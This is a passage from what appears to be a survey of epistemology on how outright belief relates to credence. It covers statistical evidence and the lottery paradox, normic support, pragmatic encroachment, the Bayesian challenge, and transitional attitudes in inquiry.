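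Extreme odds cause a different problem for Nelkin's thesis that high statistical probability alone never makes a belief rational. Suppose someone is about to flip a fair coin a hundred times. The chance of a hundred heads is less than one in 10^30, and it seems rational to believe that this won't happen. But the thesis implies that this belief isn't rational, since you have only the odds to go on.

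Oddly, the belief passes her test. If all the flips did land heads, you would stop believing that the coin was fair, which was one of your reasons for the belief. Even if you had initially given a two-headed coin only a one in a million chance, it would now be far more probable than a fair one. So the thesis rules out more than the test that is supposed to support it, and a defender of Nelkin might do better to keep only the test.

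### Whether you would have believed it anyway

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, look instead at what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. They call a belief sensitive if, had it been false, the person most probably would not have held it. They illustrate this with two lotteries:

- You hold one of a million tickets. The draw has taken place, but you have heard nothing about the result.
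- You hold one of a thousand tickets, and the winning number in the newspaper is not yours. Allowing for misprints, the chance that you have won is again one in a million.

The second case assumes a newspaper that would fail to report your win about once in a thousand times. The probabilities are equal, but most people say you know you have lost in the second case but not in the first. If you had won in the second case, the newspaper would very probably have printed your number, and you would not believe you had lost. In the first case, you would still have believed you had lost, because the odds would have been the same.

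The same goes for the phone. If Barbara had taken it, the statistic would still have pointed to Jake. If Tom had taken it, the witness would probably have named Tom. A standard legal example has the same structure. A thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. Someone sues John, who was there, for getting in without paying. It is 99 per cent probable that he did, but a court that found against him on this basis would have done so even if he had paid.

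In *What Else Justification Could Be*, Smith describes a case that poses a problem for this account. Bob has a ticket in a hundred-ticket local lottery and watches the draw on television. His ticket wins, but the person drawing it hallucinates and reads out a different number. Bob reasonably concludes that he has lost and throws the ticket away. He holds this belief even though it is false, so it isn't sensitive.

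Enoch and colleagues reply that misleading evidence of any kind can fail the test, but statistical evidence fails it even when it is good. This is a fair defence of their distinction between kinds of evidence. They don't claim that sensitivity is necessary for knowledge, only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal. But Bob's belief is rational even though it is insensitive, so insensitivity alone can't be what makes it irrational to believe that Jake took the phone.

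### Errors that need explaining

Smith, who thinks a belief is justified only if its falsity would need special explanation, adapts an example from Nelkin's *The lottery paradox, knowledge and rationality* (2000). His computer chooses its background colour at random, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. He turns it on and leaves the room without seeing the screen. Bruce, who knows nothing about the random choice, walks in and sees a blue background. Bruce could be hallucinating, or a coloured light could be shining on the screen, so he runs a higher risk of error in believing it is blue than Smith would. Yet Bruce can simply say that the background is blue, while Smith should say that it almost certainly is but that he hasn't looked.

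If Bruce is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as a problem with his eyes or the lighting. Smith's belief that the screen is blue could be false without any such explanation, because the number that produces red is as ordinary an outcome as any of the numbers that produce blue.

Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. Evidence gives a proposition "normic support" if, among the worlds that fit the evidence, the most normal ones where the proposition holds are more normal than any where it fails. Normality here depends on what needs explaining, not on what happens most often. Tim may normally be home by six even if he has been late every day this month, because roadworks explain each late arrival. Smith holds that a belief is justified only if it has normic support, however probable it is.

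In a fair lottery, a world in which ticket 1 wins is as normal as one in which any other ticket wins, so nobody is justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose. The statistic about men doesn't justify believing that Jake stole the phone either, since a theft by Barbara would need no more explanation than a theft by Jake. The witness's testimony does justify belief, because a mistake by the witness would need explaining. Bob's belief is justified too, because only something as strange as a hallucination could make it false.

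A conjunction has as much normic support as its less supported part, because the most normal way for "A and B" to be false is for that part to be false. The risks therefore don't add up as they do with probability, so Smith can keep closure without having to accept the lottery beliefs.

The same feature causes trouble in large groups. John Hawthorne observed that we have excellent statistical grounds for believing that an apparently healthy person won't soon have a fatal heart attack, and that this belief looks much like the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. Smith replies that a healthy person's sudden death would need explaining, whereas a ticket's winning would not. But suppose that a town has 100,000 healthy adults and that each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of a fatal heart attack this year. If you are justified in believing of each adult that she won't have one, then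 by closure you are justified in believing that none of them will, even though the probability of that is about one in 22,000.

Smith says that such results do not strike him as clearly disastrous, though they are why he remains officially neutral on closure. But they would be disastrous for anyone planning the town's hospital. If he gives up closure to avoid them, he loses one of his main advantages over the Lockean.

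Enoch and colleagues find Smith's view promising but complain that nobody has a good account of which facts call for explanation. The phone case supports their complaint. Whether a theft by a woman would be abnormal, and not just less common, seems to depend on why men steal more phones, which you don't know.

### Doubts about the cases

A Lockean can reply that people often base beliefs on statistics. Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, discusses two versions of this reply. Dorst points out that someone who hears a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain can happily say "I think it will rain." Kyburg argued that everyone accepts claims like "the sun will rise tomorrow", although in his view these claims have "nothing but their probability to recommend" them.

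Nagel doubts that Dorst's kind of example reveals what people believe, because "I think" often only softens a statement. In one linguist's study, more than 80 per cent of the uses of "I think" as an aside had this function. "I *think* this ticket will lose" is a cautious remark about the ticket, but "*I* think this ticket will lose" reports an opinion and makes the speaker sound as if she knows something others don't. Many philosophers would say that we know the sun will rise without inferring it from statistics, so our belief may have support beyond its high probability.

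The fact that people sensibly act on statistics does not help the Lockean either. As Enoch and colleagues note, a deli's poor record can make it rational to avoid a sandwich from there without being a good reason to believe that the sandwich is bad.

Another reply is that the statistic doesn't justify a credence of 0.91. Besides Jake's sex, you know that he attends philosophy seminars, and perhaps men who do so are only twice as likely to steal phones as women who do, which would make your credence 0.67. If you can't tell which group to compare him with, you shouldn't be confident that he did it, and the Lockean thesis doesn't require you to believe it. This seems a good reason not to rely too heavily on the phone case. But the reply doesn't apply to Smith's computer or a fair lottery, where the odds are exactly known. Enoch and colleagues add that the same problem arises for witnesses, whose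 reliability also depends on which group of cases we compare them with.

The preference for witnesses may simply be a bias, which is how Ferdinand Schoeman explained it, according to Enoch and colleagues. A variation on the phone case lends him some support. Suppose the suspects are Jake and Barbara again, and the witness who is right 85 per cent of the time says it was Barbara. The statistic favours Jake by 10 to 1 and the testimony favours Barbara by 85 to 15, so your credence that it was Jake should still be 0.64. Anyone who now believes it was Barbara believes something that is probably false, and has very likely forgotten about the statistic.

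Many people also feel that it would be unfair to Jake to think him a thief because he is a man. If that is why they are reluctant to believe it, their objection is moral, and credence might still settle what the evidence alone permits. But unfairness can't explain the reluctance in the lottery ticket and computer screen cases, where no person is under suspicion.

The legal cases are weaker evidence about belief than they look. Courts are reluctant to rely on bare statistics, and Jackson mentions this in support of the verdict about Jake. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, connect this reluctance with statistical evidence's lack of sensitivity. But Enoch and colleagues had already argued that knowledge should not matter to the law for its own sake. They ask which of two legal systems you would choose for your children. In one, courts convict only when they know that the accused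 is guilty. In the other, they sometimes convict without knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. They say that choosing the first would be a kind of "epistemological fetishism".

Their own reason for courts to distrust statistics concerns incentives. If a court would find against John whether or not he bought a ticket, the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy one. That is a good reason for a court to ignore the statistic, but it has no bearing on what a spectator should believe about John. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend the account against Michael Pardo, who thinks the law should look for a different property, safety. They also repeat their doubts about basing legal policy on epistemology. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise finds no straightforward way to get from such epistemic reasons to the conclusion that statistics should never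 be enough for legal responsibility.

### What people say about lottery tickets

Much of this debate rests on what seems reasonable to believe, and philosophers disagree about that. Almost all find it intuitive that you don't *know* your lottery ticket has lost until you hear the result. Staffel says it is also intuitive that you shouldn't believe it has lost before then. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre say that believing it seems reasonable, and that the lottery paradox would otherwise be of little interest.

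Nagel reports two studies of what other people think. In 2014, John Turri and Ori Friedman asked participants about a person who was considering buying a lottery ticket. About 80 per cent said that she was justified in believing that the ticket would lose, while 90 per cent said that she didn't know it. In surveys published in 2018, Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach also found majorities for both answers, but the majority for rational belief was significantly weaker than the majority against knowledge.

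These results are awkward for Nelkin and for Smith, who helped to produce some of them. Smith and his colleagues remark that philosophers who reject lottery beliefs seldom claim that intuition supports them. Nagel cautions that participants may have taken the question to be about whether the belief was sensible in practice, for instance for someone deciding how to spend her money, and not about whether the evidence supported it. Both studies concerned lotteries, so they don't show how many people would be willing to believe that Jake took the phone.

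Douven has tried to explain what is wrong with lottery beliefs while holding that high probability is generally enough for belief. If you tell a friend flatly that her ticket will lose, you suggest that you have inside information. Douven thinks that a belief can mislead your future self in the same way. You may later remember the belief, forget your reason for it, and assume that you had a better one than the odds. Nagel doubts this because people rarely remember the exact wording of their earlier thoughts, and because, if belief requires only high probability, you shouldn't infer anything more from remembering a belief.

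Her own explanation is that we think about small risks in more than one way. Psychologists distinguish a precise representation of a probability from a rough one, the gist, in which people treat a very small risk as no risk. In one management game, players were more than twice as likely to pay $500 to insure against a 0.25 chance of losing $1,980 as against a 0.002 chance of losing $247,500, although the expected loss is $495 in both cases. In another study, researchers told some participants that travelling without a seat belt added 0.00001 to the risk of a disabling injury on each trip, and told others the equivalent figure for a lifetime of driving, 0.33. In the first group, 10 per cent said they would change their habits, compared with 39 per cent in the second.

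Nagel thinks that switching from one way of thinking to the other can make ordinary knowledge seem to disappear. In 2018, when she was writing, anyone who followed the news could say at once that Francis was pope. But a man of his age in his part of the world had a 6.9 per cent chance of dying within a year, or about eight in a million in any given hour. People who have just thought about this figure, and haven't checked the news in the last hour, may feel that they no longer know who the pope is.

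The lottery makes people think about precise numbers from the start. Someone who reasons that 999,999 of the million tickets will lose, and therefore that hers will lose, has drawn a stronger conclusion than her premise supports. She should have concluded only that her ticket has a 0.999999 chance of losing. But she could also reason more roughly that losing is vastly more likely than winning and that it is reasonable to expect the more likely outcome, and so believe that she will lose. Nagel finds nothing wrong with this rougher reasoning. Philosophers who find the belief irrational may have the numerical reasoning in mind, while those who find it reasonable may be thinking of the rougher kind.

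If she is right, the same credence can lead to a rational belief or an irrational one depending on how the person reaches it, so a rule based only on credences would again be incomplete. Rough reasoning may be fine for one ticket or one pope, but Nagel warns against using it to combine beliefs about hundreds of world leaders, because the small risks add up.

Her explanation also suggests an experiment with the stolen phone. The statistical evidence against Jake comes as a ratio, whereas we imagine the witness as a person who saw something and hardly think about her error rate. If participants read that 15 of every 100 such witnesses name the wrong man, they might become nearly as reluctant to rely on her testimony as on the statistic.

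## When to settle a question and rely on the answer

Suppose that Maya's credences fit her evidence, that the evidence is of the right kind, and that she has an acceptable rule for turning credences into beliefs. It is still unclear what she gains by using the rule, because according to standard decision theory, her credences and preferences already settle which of her options has the highest expected value. Mark Kaplan turned this into a dilemma known as the Bayesian challenge. If acting on her beliefs leads Maya to do what her credences support, the beliefs add nothing to her decision, and if it leads her to do something else, she would be better off without them.

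In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Staffel traces the challenge to Jeffrey. After his remark about the marrow of the ordinary notion of belief, Jeffrey added, "But maybe there is more there, of value. I hope so."

### Leaving possibilities out

The most popular reply is that beliefs save effort. In Staffel's example, you want to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match, but you can't remember where the match is. Your credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and the chances of rain in the three cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. Weighting each chance by your credence gives

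0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.772.

If you simply believe that the match is in New York or Boston, you can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. This answer is slightly wrong, but you can work it out in your head.

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe a decision that works the same way. Renzo has to return a DVD before the shop closes. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but there is an even chance that it will skip his stop, making him late and leaving him with a $5 fine. Its expected cost is therefore $4.50, so he takes the express.

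Renzo has left a great deal out. Suppose there is a 0.0001 chance that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. If he includes this, he has four possibilities to consider instead of two, and the expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002. He has done twice the work to reach the same decision. Each further complication doubles the number of possibilities, so with ten in all he would have 2,048, too many to work through before the shop closes.

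When Renzo leaves out the faulty scanner, he treats it as true that his ticket will work, rather than as very probable. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, illustrates the difference with two baseball fans who can choose between two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year's World Series. The other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004. Sully takes for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees at once that the second bet can't do worse than the first and might do better. Mack wonders whether they really won that year, decides that they very probably did, and concludes that the second bet is very probably better. Both choose the second bet, but only Sully has left out the possibility that another team won in 2004.

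One can calculate how much this distorts the result. Let e be a person's credence in the possibility she removes. If she scales up her other credences to fill the gap, her estimate changes by

e × (average value in the possibilities she keeps − value in the one she removes).

In the tennis example this is 0.04 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.028, the difference between 0.8 and 0.772. So whether a possibility is safe to ignore depends both on your credence in it and on how different things would be if it were true.

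In this reply to the Bayesian challenge, Ross and Schroeder accept that people with infinite cognitive resources would not need outright belief. They compare belief with intention. Michael Bratman argued that limited agents have to settle in advance what they will do, because they can't weigh every option at each moment, and Ross and Schroeder think that such agents also have to settle what is true. If they are right, the ideal agent in the theorems about belief and credence has no use for outright beliefs, because it can handle any number of possibilities.

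Belief may not be the only attitude that saves effort. Alexander Dinges has argued that credences can save effort too, and Palmira (2023), in *Reasoning Simplifying Attitudes*, argues that acceptance and even imagination can. (To accept something, in this sense, is to choose to treat it as true for some purpose, however confident one is of it.) But acceptance is voluntary, as Staffel points out, whereas we usually take things for granted without noticing, and most of what Renzo leaves out never crosses his mind.

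In *Settling the Unsettled*, Jackson doubts that the only purpose of belief is to save effort. For instance, most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it, so anyone who values knowledge has another reason to want beliefs.

### When a sure gain is a bad bet

Removing a possibility from consideration is dangerous when a lot depends on it. In another of Ross and Schroeder's cases, Sarah has three sandwiches in her fridge: peanut butter, tuna and almond butter. Hannah, who made them, told her the almond butter one is on the right, but Sarah can't tell it from the peanut butter one by looking. Her nephew Algernon slightly prefers almond butter to tuna, and peanuts would kill him.

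Suppose Sarah's credence that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter is 0.98. Compared with giving Algernon the tuna, giving him that sandwich gains 1 if she is right and loses 100 if she is wrong (which puts a low price on a nephew). The expected value is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

But if Sarah takes it for granted that the sandwich is almond butter, she considers only the first outcome and sees a sure gain of 1. If the guest had no allergies, a mistake might mean a loss of only 4. The expected value would then be 0.98 − 0.08 = 0.90, and taking the matter for granted would do no harm.

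Sarah can't calculate every time whether it is safe to leave a possibility out. As Ross and Schroeder argue, a calculation that includes every possibility is as unmanageable as the one she was trying to avoid. If it leaves some out, she needs another calculation to check that this is safe, and so on without end.

### Thresholds that rise with the stakes

One remedy is to deny that Sarah believes it when Algernon is the guest. Dorit Ganson and, in his early work, Weatherson held that the confidence needed for belief depends on a person's practical situation. Roughly, she believes something only if her credence is high enough to make it rational to act as if it were true in the choices that matter. When acting on a proposition gains G if it is true and loses L if it is false, this requires a credence above

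L / (L + G).

This is the accuracy theorists' formula, with practical losses in place of the penalty for a false belief. The threshold is 0.8 for the guest without allergies and 100/101, or about 0.990, for Algernon. Sarah's credence of 0.98 is enough in the first case but not in the second.

Ross and Schroeder object that beliefs would then change for no good reason. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not confident enough to bet her life on it for a penny. On this view, if somebody offered her that bet, she would stop believing that steel is stronger, although she would have learned nothing about steel. Schroeder, writing alone, finds such instability especially troubling when people can predict it. If Stella knows that the offer will arrive at noon and expire at one, she can expect to lose her belief at noon and get it back when the offer expires.

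The view also has trouble when nothing is at stake. Hardly anyone's decisions depend on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache was ever exactly twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long, so even a tiny credence in this would be high enough to act on. Weatherson's early theory also required a credence above 0.5, but he now thinks this wasn't enough. When he has no decisions to make, the theory implies that he believes the next die he rolls will land on 1, 2, 3 or 4, even though he knows the chance of this is only two thirds.

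Under the early theory, even a trivial choice can make someone lose a belief. David has to pick one of two equally good tins of chickpeas, and he is almost certain that neither has expired. If he took it as given that the first hasn't expired, he would slightly prefer it, because there would still be a small chance that the second had. The theory therefore implies that he doesn't believe the first tin is in date.

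These objections led Weatherson to change his view. On his new view, a person believes something only if she is willing to take it as given in at least one possible decision, which rules out the belief about the die. Taking it as given must also make no difference to how she answers any question that currently interests her. For David, that question is which tin to pick, not which has the higher expected utility. But Weatherson still thinks that Stella loses her belief when she considers the bet. He allows that a stubborn person could keep believing something however much was at stake, though this would be irrational.

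Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) make a milder proposal in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*. They hold that the evidence may permit both believing and suspending judgement, and that practical considerations can then help decide between the two. This proposal does not help when the evidence permits only belief and the risk is still too great.

### Believing something without relying on it

Ross and Schroeder want Stella to keep her belief. They propose that believing something involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, and that this disposition is overridden when the bad consequences of a mistake are salient. Sarah believes throughout that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter. When Algernon is in the kitchen, the thought of his allergy overrides her disposition, and she treats the claim as merely probable. After he goes home, she can rely on the belief again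 without forming it anew.

This arrangement saves effort, which on their account is part of what makes beliefs rational. They suggest that rational beliefs come from procedures that best balance the effort of thinking against the value of the conclusions. Dropping a belief whenever the stakes rose and forming it again whenever they fell would waste effort. They defend a limited form of consistency on the same grounds, since checking a new belief once against closely related ones takes less effort than checking for contradictions every time one uses it.

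Weatherson objects that Stella ends up incoherent. She believes that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, and that if it is, taking the bet will win her a penny at no cost. She can surely conclude from these two beliefs that the bet will win her a penny at no cost. She would like a penny, yet she rationally turns the bet down. Weatherson finds this harder to accept than the idea that she loses her belief for a while.

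Ross and Schroeder could reply that Stella is disposed to treat the conclusion as true, just as she is with the premise, but that the risk to her life overrides both dispositions. This seems a fair description of someone who says "Of course I'd win, but I'm not betting my life on it." A more practical worry is that this safeguard works only when the person thinks of the danger. If Sarah is thinking about something else, she may hand Algernon the sandwich before she remembers his allergy.

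### Switching between belief and credence

Jackson has proposed a related remedy that relies on dualism: a person has both a belief and a credence, and should use the belief when the stakes are low and the credence when they are high. Sarah can rationally believe that the sandwich is almond butter even while Algernon is there, but she would be wrong to rely on that belief when deciding what to give him.

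Sarah then has to know when to switch. Sometimes another person prompts the switch. In one of Staffel's examples, you tell a friend that your bus will get you to her house at six. She mentions that it would be very bad if you came any later, so you start to think about delays. If you had to monitor the stakes yourself by calculating with credences, it would be hard to see what effort the belief saved you. Nagel's work suggests a mechanism that takes less effort, in which people switch to credences when they move from automatic to deliberate thinking.

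Even a well-timed switch may take a lot of work. When you stop considering Los Angeles, your credences in New York and Boston should each rise from 0.48 to 0.5 so that they still add up to 1. John Harsanyi and Roger Clarke, who also identifies belief with a credence of 1 in a context, proposed that people adjust all their remaining credences as if they had learned that the possibility was false. Staffel calls this pseudo-conditionalization. It is easy with three cities, but in general it is as hard as real conditionalization, which is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know of no method that is efficient in every case. Experiments suggest that people only approximate conditionalization. If they had to do something like this whenever they relied on a belief, they might not save any effort.

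Staffel concludes that people use less demanding methods and tolerate some incoherence. For example, you might drop the possibility of Los Angeles and leave your other credences alone. Your credences would then be 0.768 in rain and 0.192 in no rain, which add up to only 0.96, though 0.768 happens to be closer to the correct answer than 0.8 is. Kinney, in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, accepts that pseudo-conditionalization is too demanding and offers a different account of how beliefs help.

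Staffel also concludes that if the point of belief is to save effort, its norms can't be so demanding that following them uses up the effort saved. Such norms would be like a university providing bicycles so that students can cross the campus faster, then forbidding them to cycle faster than walking pace. Closure and complete consistency seem to be this demanding for a person with thousands of beliefs. Philosophers who want a rule that guarantees both therefore can't easily answer the Bayesian challenge by saying that beliefs simplify reasoning.

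### Attitudes held while thinking

A person also has to decide when to form a belief. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel distinguishes gathering evidence from thinking about what it supports. During a stretch of such thinking, a person has transitional attitudes towards the possible answers, and the attitudes that conclude it are terminal.

In her main example, Manny commits a murder and frames Fred for it. Detective Fletcher looks over the evidence and is at first 90 per cent confident that Fred did it. She then thinks harder, without gathering new evidence, and notices that some details don't fit. She ends up only 2 per cent confident that Fred did it and believes that he is innocent. Her credence of 0.90 was transitional and her credence of 0.02 is terminal.

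In a second version, the odd details leave her with a credence of 0.5 that someone framed Fred, and she returns to the scene to find out. That credence is also terminal, because she has finished assessing the evidence she has, even though she is still investigating.

Suspended judgement can play either role too. Staffel thinks belief can only be terminal, because it settles a question. She relies on Jane Friedman, who argues that it is incoherent to believe an answer to a question while still inquiring into it. Fletcher can form beliefs during her investigation, but only about questions she has finished with. For example, the cigarette ends at the scene have filters, and she has only ever seen Fred smoke unfiltered cigarettes, so she can conclude that the ends aren't his while still wondering who the murderer is.

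Friedman's claim is open to doubt, because people sometimes go back to check that they have locked the door even though they believe they have. Ross and Schroeder's account can easily describe this, since it allows a person to believe the door is locked and, for the moment, not treat it as true. Still, it would be unwise to rely on an answer that another minute of thought might overturn, and Staffel's distinction explains why.

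The distinction affects every rule for deriving belief from credence. With a threshold of 0.85, Fletcher's first credence would have been enough for her to believe that Fred was a murderer. Such a rule should therefore apply only to terminal credences, so we can't work out someone's beliefs from her credences without also knowing whether she has finished thinking.

The usual norms for credence don't fit transitional attitudes well either. Una, a logic student, has to say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. Her credence starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after she draws up a truth table, and gets very close to 1 after she also constructs a proof. The formula is a tautology, so the probability axioms require her to have been certain of it from the start. But she would have been foolish to be certain before doing any work. Fletcher would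 likewise have been irrational to think Fred innocent before she spotted the odd details, although her evidence supported his innocence all along.

In *Unfinished Business*, Staffel (2025) therefore distinguishes two standards. Attitudes held in the middle of reasoning can be rational *pro tem*, or for the time being, while conclusions have to be rational *pro toto*, or all told. Fletcher's credence of 0.90 can meet the first standard because it was a reasonable response to her reasoning so far. It fails the second because her total evidence doesn't support it.

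### When to stop thinking

Someone who runs out of time may have to act on a transitional credence. If Una's exam ends before she can write the proof, she will answer "tautology" based on her 0.8 credence, even though she hasn't finished thinking about the question. Staffel thinks a person finishes when she completes whatever procedure she is using to assess the evidence. A less careful student who planned to do only the truth table would therefore be finished at the point where Una still had a proof to write.

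This explains when someone has stopped, but not when she should. David Thorstad, whose book is the subject of Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, treats inquiry as a series of practical decisions under limits of time, memory and effort. Suppose a correct answer is worth 5 marks. With a credence of 0.8, Una can expect 4 marks, and a proof that made her almost certain of the right answer would raise this to nearly 5. She should write the proof if spending the time on something else would gain her fewer marks.

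If when to stop thinking about a question depends on whether more thought is worth the time and effort, the stakes can affect what people believe even if the threshold for belief never moves. An engineer checking a bridge should think longer than a student with 5 marks to gain, and she may find a mistake the student would have missed.

### What should reopen a question

New information can reopen a question, as the café owner's call did for Maya, and so can a reason to doubt one's own reasoning. Staffel's *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* describes Claire and Mallory, who agree to split a lunch bill. Claire calculates that they each owe $25, and Mallory gets $27. Claire happens to be right, but she can tell only that at least one of them has made a mistake.

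Some philosophers say that Claire should stick to her answer because her calculation was correct. Others say that she should become less confident of it, and a third group say that she should keep the answer while believing that she isn't justified in holding it. Staffel's view is that Claire should stop treating $25 as a conclusion. She can still hold it as a transitional attitude while she does the sum again. (How confident she should be in the meantime is a question about the move from belief back to credence.)

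Palmira similarly holds in *The Rational Inquirer* (2025) that when a peer disagrees with you, you have a duty to double-check your answer but may keep it as a hypothesis while you do.

Raising the stakes doesn't by itself give someone a reason to think she was wrong. On the views that let Sarah keep her belief, Algernon's visit is only a reason not to rely on it that day. But the visit can make checking worthwhile, and she could just ring Hannah.

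Beliefs save people little effort if they reopen questions at every opportunity. According to Staffel, Justin Dallmann has shown that thinkers with limited capacities benefit from ignoring further evidence once it seems unlikely to change their views much. This fits the view that beliefs are something like plans, which help people manage their workload only if they don't constantly reconsider them. Staffel adds that someone can decline to look at more evidence about the buses and still switch to using her credence instead of her belief when it really matters that she arrives by six.

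This policy is risky because small pieces of evidence add up. Suppose Maya believes something with a credence of 0.98, which is odds of 49 to 1, and hears a report that is twice as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. Taking it into account would lower the odds to 24.5 to 1 and her credence to 0.96, which hardly seems worth the trouble. But ten such reports, if independent, would bring the odds to 49 to 1,024, a credence of less than 0.05. If she ignored each report because it would make so little difference, she would go on believing something that is almost certainly false. She can safely ignore small pieces of evidence only if she keeps a rough count of them.

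## Going from belief to credence, and whether reasoning can cross between them

Anyone who switches from a belief to a credence when the stakes rise needs a credence to switch to. Suppose Sarah has believed all morning that the right-hand sandwich is almond butter. When Algernon comes into the kitchen, she has to decide whether she is confident enough to give it to him. If she gains 1 by being right and loses 100 by being wrong, she needs a credence above about 0.990 to give him the sandwich.

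Her belief alone doesn't settle whether her credence is high enough to make giving Algernon the sandwich worthwhile. If her threshold for belief is 0.8, her credence could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Giving him the sandwich has an expected value of −19.2 at a credence of 0.8 and about 0.5 at 0.995. The odds rule allows an even wider range. With t = 0.8, someone who believes that a particular possibility is actual can have a credence in it as low as 2/3 if there are three possibilities, and as low as 1/14 if there are 53. In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) removes the lower limit altogether, arguing that a person can rationally think something is true however low her credence in it, and that thinking is probably just believing.

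Other beliefs can narrow the range. Suppose Maya believes that her umbrella is at the café but would suspend judgement between the bus and the office if she learned that it wasn't there. At a threshold of 0.8, neither the bus nor the office can then be four or more times as probable as the other. But different credences still meet this condition, such as 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for the café, the bus and the office, or 0.82, 0.05 and 0.13.

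### Was the credence there all along?

Perhaps Sarah already has a credence and only needs to find out what it is. In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, Clarke and Staffel (2022) disagree about whether belief and credence are separate attitudes. Clarke thinks that belief is a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse. He follows Frank Ramsey, who held that the degree of a belief is roughly how far we are prepared to act on it. Ramsey denied that the degree is the strength of a feeling, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted." He also proved that a person's preferences, if they meet certain conditions, fix both her credences and how much she values each outcome.

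Sarah could therefore look for her credence by imagining other guests. If she would serve the sandwich to someone for whom a mistake meant a loss of 30, but not to someone for whom it meant a loss of 100, her credence is between 30/31 and 100/101, or roughly 0.97 to 0.99. This works if she already has settled preferences about such guests. If she instead makes up her answers as she goes along, she is forming her credence in the process.

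Holton thinks we have no credences to discover. Jackson quotes him as saying that the Bayesian approach is "quite foreign to us", though Holton accepts that people also have what he calls partial beliefs. For him, when Sarah starts to worry about Algernon, she takes seriously both that the sandwich is almond butter and that it isn't, without attaching a number to either. Jackson replies that we are more confident of some of our beliefs than of others, which is hard to explain if belief is the only attitude we have.

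Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, keep credences but identify them with beliefs about evidential probability, which is how probable something is given a body of evidence. Suppose a fair coin toss has decided whether the next toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. The objective chance of heads on that next toss is now 0 or 1, but the evidential probability for someone who didn't see the first toss is 1/2. On this view, Sarah gets a credence by forming an opinion about how likely the sandwich is to be almond butter. She may have had no such opinion before Algernon arrived.

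If she has to form the credence afresh, it matters whether she can reach it by reasoning from what she believes.

### From knowledge to certainty

Dogramaci (2018), in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning*, proposes that if you know something, you may on that basis adopt a credence of 1 in it, unless you have strong enough reasons not to. He adapts this rule from a requirement that Ian Hacking proposed in 1967.

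Dogramaci's rule is part of his answer to a problem with the probability axioms. They require everyone's credence that the trillionth digit of π is a 2 to be either 0 or 1, because mathematics settles the answer. But 1/10 seems a rational credence for someone who hasn't worked it out. Under the rule, she can keep that credence until she knows the answer and then become certain. Dogramaci makes the rule a permission because nobody should clutter her mind with pointless conclusions, but he thinks such a permission can become an obligation when she is, or ought to be, interested in the question.

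The rule looks too permissive for everyday knowledge. If Maya knows that her umbrella is at the café, the rule permits her to become certain of it, and she should then be willing to bet on it at any odds. An author who knows each of the hundred claims in her book is likewise permitted to become certain of each, and the axioms then require her to be certain that the whole book is correct.

Dogramaci could answer that her past mistakes defeat the permission. But almost everyone has made similar mistakes, so the rule might then rarely apply. He admits that such self-doubt poses a deep sceptical challenge, and allows that it might rule out both certainty and knowledge while leaving high credences intact.

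He slightly prefers a version in which you must grasp a proof of the proposition, not merely know that the proposition is true. If full belief is a credence of 1, as Clarke has argued elsewhere, anyone who knows something already has a credence of 1 in it, and the original rule is trivial. The proof version is also more plausible for π, but it doesn't apply to Sarah, who has no proof of what is in the sandwich.

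Drucker, in *Changes in Attitude* (2021), objects that the rule would permit this reasoning: "She'll get a corgi. So, it's absolutely certain that she'll get a corgi." The inference sounds bad, and he thinks it is bad on any plausible account of belief. If belief is a credence above some threshold below 1, the speaker has jumped from high confidence to complete confidence. If belief is a credence of 1, she was already certain and has inferred nothing. If belief requires a credence of 1 but is a distinct state, the inference should sound as good as any other, and it doesn't.

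The objection is weaker against the proof version. "Seven times thirteen is 91, so it's certain that 91 isn't prime" sounds fine. Drucker could say that anyone who follows the multiplication is already certain of the premise, so they have only moved from one certainty to another.

A more modest conclusion would be that she will *probably* get a corgi. Drucker points out that this still doesn't give the speaker a credence. A credence greater than 0.5 must have some more specific value, and that value would have to come from somewhere other than the belief.

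### Conservation of Attitudes

Drucker generalizes from these failures that epistemic rationality never requires anyone to have one type of attitude merely because she has attitudes of another type. He calls this principle Conservation of Attitudes. It covers only attitudes that can be accurate or inaccurate, which include belief and credence but not desire. As a rough test, two attitudes differ in type if we have to measure their accuracy differently. Belief and credence differ in this way, since a belief is simply true or false, whereas a credence such as 0.9 can be closer to or further from the truth.

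His argument has three steps:

1. If having one type of attitude required a person to have another, she could meet the requirement by reasoning well from the first to the second.
2. Nobody can reason well from one type of attitude to another.
3. So there are no such requirements.

The first step assumes that people can be at fault only for failing to do what they can do rationally, and that the rational way to form a new attitude is to reason to it. Drucker takes reasoning to be a process in which a person bases the new attitude on her premises, so that we can assess the attitude as well or badly grounded and credit or blame her for it. He says that he has "no idea" whether the principle is right, though he leans towards it.

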